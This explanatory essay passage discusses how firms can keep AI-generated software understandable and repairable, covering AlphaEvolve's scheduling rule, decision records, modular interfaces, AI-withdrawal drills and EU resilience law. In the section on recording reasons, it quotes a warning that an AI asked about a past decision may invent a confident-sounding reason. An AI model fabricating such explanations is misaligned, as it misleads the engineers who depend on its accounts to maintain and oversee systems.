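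AlphaEvolve produced a scoring rule a few lines long. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*). Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so the job would take half of each, and the score is −(½ + ½ + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 8 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so the job would take half of the processors but only ⅛ of the memory, and the score is −4.875. Borg therefore picks A, which has room for two such jobs. Two of them on B would use all its free processors and leave 48 gigabytes of memory that no other job could use.

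Google DeepMind reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and that Borg had used it for over a year by May 2025. It also says that engineers can interpret readable code, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, says that if a neural network assigned the jobs and something broke, engineers wouldn't know how to debug it. With the rule, an engineer who sees a strange placement can redo the calculation.

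The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares how five such systems test their designs and finds that only AlphaEvolve's results are reported to be used in production. Beyer (2026) announced in July that AlphaEvolve was now available to all Google Cloud customers and would return human-readable code.

People can read a rule without knowing why it works. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which describes a rival system, dismisses the scheduling result as a "black-box" improvement. That label is unfair, because the formula has just four terms, but it is partly true. Programmers often fill the fullest suitable machine first, to keep others free. This rule does the opposite when two machines are equally well balanced, because *c* and *m* are smaller on the emptier one. Engineers can't tell from the formula why that suited Google's workloads. If the workloads change, they may need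 the simulator to find a better rule, so they have to maintain the simulator too.

### When the readable design performs worse

Google's researchers found that the short rule also did better than a neural network trained by trial and error, so Google didn't have to sacrifice performance for readable code. Kohli thought such a network might do better on this kind of problem. If it did, a firm would have to decide how much performance to give up for code that people can read.

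Suppose the network recovered 1% of Google's computing resources and the readable rule recovered 0.7%. Choosing the rule would waste 0.3% of capacity, equivalent to leaving every machine idle for about 26 hours a year. That would be worthwhile if the rule saved engineers from more than 26 hours a year of outages they couldn't diagnose, or from fewer if outages also drove customers away. If the gap were 10% of capacity, the rule would have to save them from more than 36 days of such outages a year, and few firms would choose it.

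Google has accepted less readable code where the gain was large. Its AlphaEvolve system edited low-level instructions that a compiler had generated for a central calculation in AI models, making it up to 32.5% faster. Engineers don't normally edit such instructions, but they could compare the new version with the original on the same inputs, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct. An owner who can check fast code against a slower original, and switch back to the original if needed, loses little if few people can read the fast version.

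Engineers can also confine the unreadable part to a narrow job. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a model that predicts how long a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) will keep running. In one example, the model predicts that a new machine will last 0.2 days, but after the machine has run for a day, the prediction changes to four more days. Borg, Google's cluster manager, feeds these predictions into an existing scoring function designed to group machines that will finish at about the same time. Engineers can check the predictions against when the machines actually stopped, without understanding the model.

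*Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) notes that learned schedulers outperform traditional ones but are hard to put into practice, and it trains a simpler, readable model to imitate a learned scheduler's decisions. Engineers can trace every decision if the owner runs the readable model. If the owner keeps running the original and uses the imitation only to explain it, the explanation may be wrong in the unusual cases that engineers need to investigate.

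Kohli points out that simplicity has no crisp definition because it depends on the reader, so an automatic evaluator can't easily reward it. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid clutter, its code became tidier but passed fewer tests. Making a large program readable also doesn't help a firm much if nobody reads it.

### Recording reasons and rebuilding understanding

An intent record preserves information that even readable code leaves out. Storey recommends decision records, in which a team writes down what it decided, why, and which options it rejected. For the billing program's retry delay, the team would name the bank that requires it, note that an immediate retry was rejected, and record where to find the bank's rules, so that a later engineer can check whether those rules still apply.

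If a record takes 15 minutes and the program changes 12 times a month, the firm spends 36 hours a year on records. In the earlier example, engineers without AI spent 50 hours reading unfamiliar code before they could make one change. A year of records would make up for the time spent on them if they saved 36 of those 50 hours once.

Storey reports that some practitioners still think this is wasted effort because a team can reconstruct what it needs when it needs it. Teams can often reconstruct how code works, but not unwritten reasons like the bank's. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review warned that an AI asked about an old decision may "invent a confident-sounding reason". Records that an agent writes during the work are safer, especially if they separate what people asked for from what the agent chose.

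Records alone can't restore understanding, since Naur's group B had the answers in its documents and missed them. Storey also suggests walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write. At 200 lines an hour, a team that meets for an hour a week covers about 10,000 lines a year and would need 40 years for the whole billing program, so it has to choose which parts to cover. A practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review lists logins, payments, data deletion and database changes as areas where people most need to stay in charge.

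A team can also have an agent build a feature again with a different design or different tests. Storey proposes this to rebuild understanding, now that generating code takes little effort. For example, the engineers might ask for a second version of the refund code, work out why it treats a partial refund differently, and then delete it. Oertel and colleagues' experiment gives the idea some indirect support, because people found more faults in code they had prompted a chatbot to write than in code they had never seen. But the engineers will learn very little if they only run the new version and check that it passes its tests.

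Storey warns against automating understanding. An agent can produce a clear explanation of the billing program in minutes, and a manager who sees it may conclude that the team understands the program. If the team doesn't, the explanation makes that harder to detect. A team could test what its members know by having them predict what a change will do before they run it. Storey considers an unexpected result a reliable sign that understanding is missing.

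Some practitioners build a similar check into everyday work by configuring an agent to quiz developers about generated code and block each change until the developer can explain it. A developer in a hurry can easily cheat by asking another AI for the answers. Tavantzis and colleagues advise organisations not to judge individuals by their comprehension scores, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know. They also call for researchers to test the practices in real teams.

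### Parts that people can replace without understanding them

A firm needs to understand less of its program if it can replace the parts separately. Engineers make this possible by giving each part a small interface, an agreed list of what goes in and what comes out, and changing that interface as rarely as they can. AlphaEvolve's scoring rule, for example, receives four numbers about a job and a machine and returns a score. Borg applies the rule only after excluding machines that can't run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. Engineers could swap in another rule without understanding the current one.

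In the billing program, a part that calculates sales tax might receive a country, a type of product, a price and a date, and return the tax due. If agents wrote its code and nobody can repair it, the firm can buy a commercial tax calculator and connect it in the same place. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review has people write the interfaces and lets AI write the rest.

Dividing the program into parts with short interfaces could greatly reduce how much engineers have to read. Suppose the 400,000 lines consist of 40 parts of 10,000 lines, each with an interface that takes 100 lines to describe. At 200 lines an hour, engineers could read all the interfaces in 20 hours and one faulty part in another 50. Reading the whole program would take 2,000 hours.

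But this works only if the interface covers everything that other parts rely on. If the tax calculator also corrects misspelled addresses in the customer database, and its interface doesn't include this, a replacement that returns the right tax will still cause problems for parts that rely on the corrections. Engineers can reduce this risk by denying each part access to data outside its interface. They can also practice installing a replacement while the old part still works, because hidden dependencies are much easier to find before an emergency.

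Some faults arise between parts that each work correctly. For example, the part that collects payments may try again after 10 seconds without an answer, while the part that contacts the bank waits 15 seconds. Each follows its own interface, but together they can charge a customer twice. Even if the parts' internals are beyond anyone's understanding, somebody has to understand how the parts work together.

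Boundaries can also reduce performance. Adrian Thompson's tone detector used physical effects that engineers normally keep out of their circuits, and a program that agents optimise as a whole may similarly run faster than one they have to divide into parts. Agents don't reliably keep to boundaries either. In tests by Orlanski and colleagues, agents kept adding new features to functions that were already too complicated.

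### A withdrawal drill

A firm can find out whether these measures work by taking AI away for a day. In a withdrawal drill, a team has to diagnose a fault and make a change without AI in a set time, using a copy of the system so that no customer suffers. For the billing program, the drill might go like this:

1. An organiser outside the team plants a fault that charges some customers twice, and writes tests that the team can't see.
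2. The firm blocks all AI tools, including any agents that restart the copy when it jams.
3. The team has eight hours to find the fault, fix it and change one country's tax rate.
4. The organiser runs the hidden tests, and the team lists whatever slowed it down, such as a missing password or a rule that nobody could explain.

The firm should set the time limit beforehand, according to how long its customers could tolerate the fault. If four engineers do this every quarter, it takes 128 hours a year, or just under 2% of their working time. The firm would also get a realistic estimate of how long a change takes without AI, which it needs to predict how fast its backlog would grow.

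Passing a few drills wouldn't prove that the team could cope. As with software tests, even ten passes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. A one-day drill also can't show what would happen in the sixth month, when engineers have left and libraries need replacing. A team might prepare only for the kinds of fault it expects, so the organiser should vary the faults and sometimes give no warning. The list of obstacles the team meets is probably more valuable than whether it passes.

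No organisation seems to have published the results of a full withdrawal drill, although some firms may run them privately. *AI Play/Pause Days*, from the software company Atlassian, describes the closest exercise. About 120 people there used AI as much as possible for one day, then did similar work without it the next. On the second day, over 80% felt an urge to ask AI, and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use it. But Atlassian's instructions allow exceptions for essential work, and nobody had to repair anything.

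Synthetic Users, a software company, spent four hours in March 2026 practising for a failure of its web host combined with problems at its AI provider. Its report describes switching to backup systems, not engineers repairing code unaided. sysdesign-wiki describes a drill in April in which more than 200 staff at the internet company Cloudflare practised backup ways of authorising emergency access.

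InfoQ (2026) recommends regular simulations to keep people's skills up as AI takes over more of incident response. Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, has given a talk on how over-reliance on AI can double recovery times, though this figure comes from stories of real incidents and is not a measured average. Microsoft now wants to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by having AI agents help with diagnosis. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, reports that the company's engineers exchanged over 11,000 messages during November's email outage because the data they needed was scattered. Using agents could help customers a great deal, but it would leave engineers with less practice for an outage that also disabled the agents.

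### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to prepare for losing a technology supplier. Under Article 28(8), a firm that relies on an outside supplier for a critical or important function must be able to leave that supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its clients. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house.

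Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) summarises the more detailed rules. A firm needs a separate, tested exit plan for each such contract, and the tests must consider unforeseen and persistent interruptions. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. Microsoft warns customers that moving work to another Microsoft region may not count as an exit.

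Firms find it hard to show that their exit plans would work at short notice. UK Finance, the British industry body, says many UK firms don't fully understand which systems, data and subcontractors their services depend on. The vendor Codekeeper describes a stressed exit test as one that assumes the supplier gives no notice and no help. This resembles a withdrawal drill, but a firm may pass it by switching to another supplier. If a bank's critical systems depended on one company's coding agents, DORA could well apply, but the bank could comply by switching to another company's agents.

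The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, from routers to software packages. Manufacturers will have to handle security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer may use AI to find and fix the flaws, and nothing in the act requires it to keep people who could do so without AI. It would still have to provide customers with fixes if its AI became unavailable, so it has some reason to prepare for that.

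Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Someone who can stop a system can't necessarily repair it. The act covers systems that contain AI, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary billing program just because AI agents had written it.

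None of the three laws requires that people be able to maintain a system without AI. DORA would be the easiest to extend, because it already requires tested plans. A regulator could ask banks to include a scenario in which every outside AI supplier is unavailable for a month.

### Who pays when competitors skip these measures

Walkthroughs, record-keeping and drills together take up about 5% of the four engineers' working time if they spend an hour a week on walkthroughs. The makers of HTMX, a tool for building websites, have proposed going further with "No AI Fridays". Global Nerdy quotes their argument that if AI really makes people so much more productive, it should be easy to give it up one day a week to limit its downsides.

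Competition weakens that argument. Suppose AI doubles what a programmer can do in a day. Each week, a firm that avoids AI on Fridays does what would take nine days without AI, up from five before it adopted AI, but a rival that uses AI every day does ten days' worth. If AI multiplies output by ten instead, the firm does 41 days' worth and its rival 50, so the firm is 18% behind instead of 10%. As AI becomes more productive, the firm can more easily get enough done without using it on Fridays, but it also falls further behind its rival.

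The rival keeps the savings while nothing goes wrong, but it may not pay the full cost of a failure. Kerner (2026), in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, describes how Microsoft's November outage disrupted businesses that weren't its customers. Such businesses have no contract under which to claim compensation and had no say in how Microsoft maintained its systems.

A large customer can change this by refusing to buy from a supplier that hasn't passed a drill, preferably one in which the customer chooses the fault. The supplier will probably charge more, so the large customer pays for the assurance and smaller customers benefit without paying. A legal requirement would spread the cost across all suppliers in a market, including foreign ones if it applied to everyone who sold there. But small firms would find the cost harder to bear, because a quarterly drill takes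 four engineers 128 hours a year whether their program bills a thousand customers or a million.
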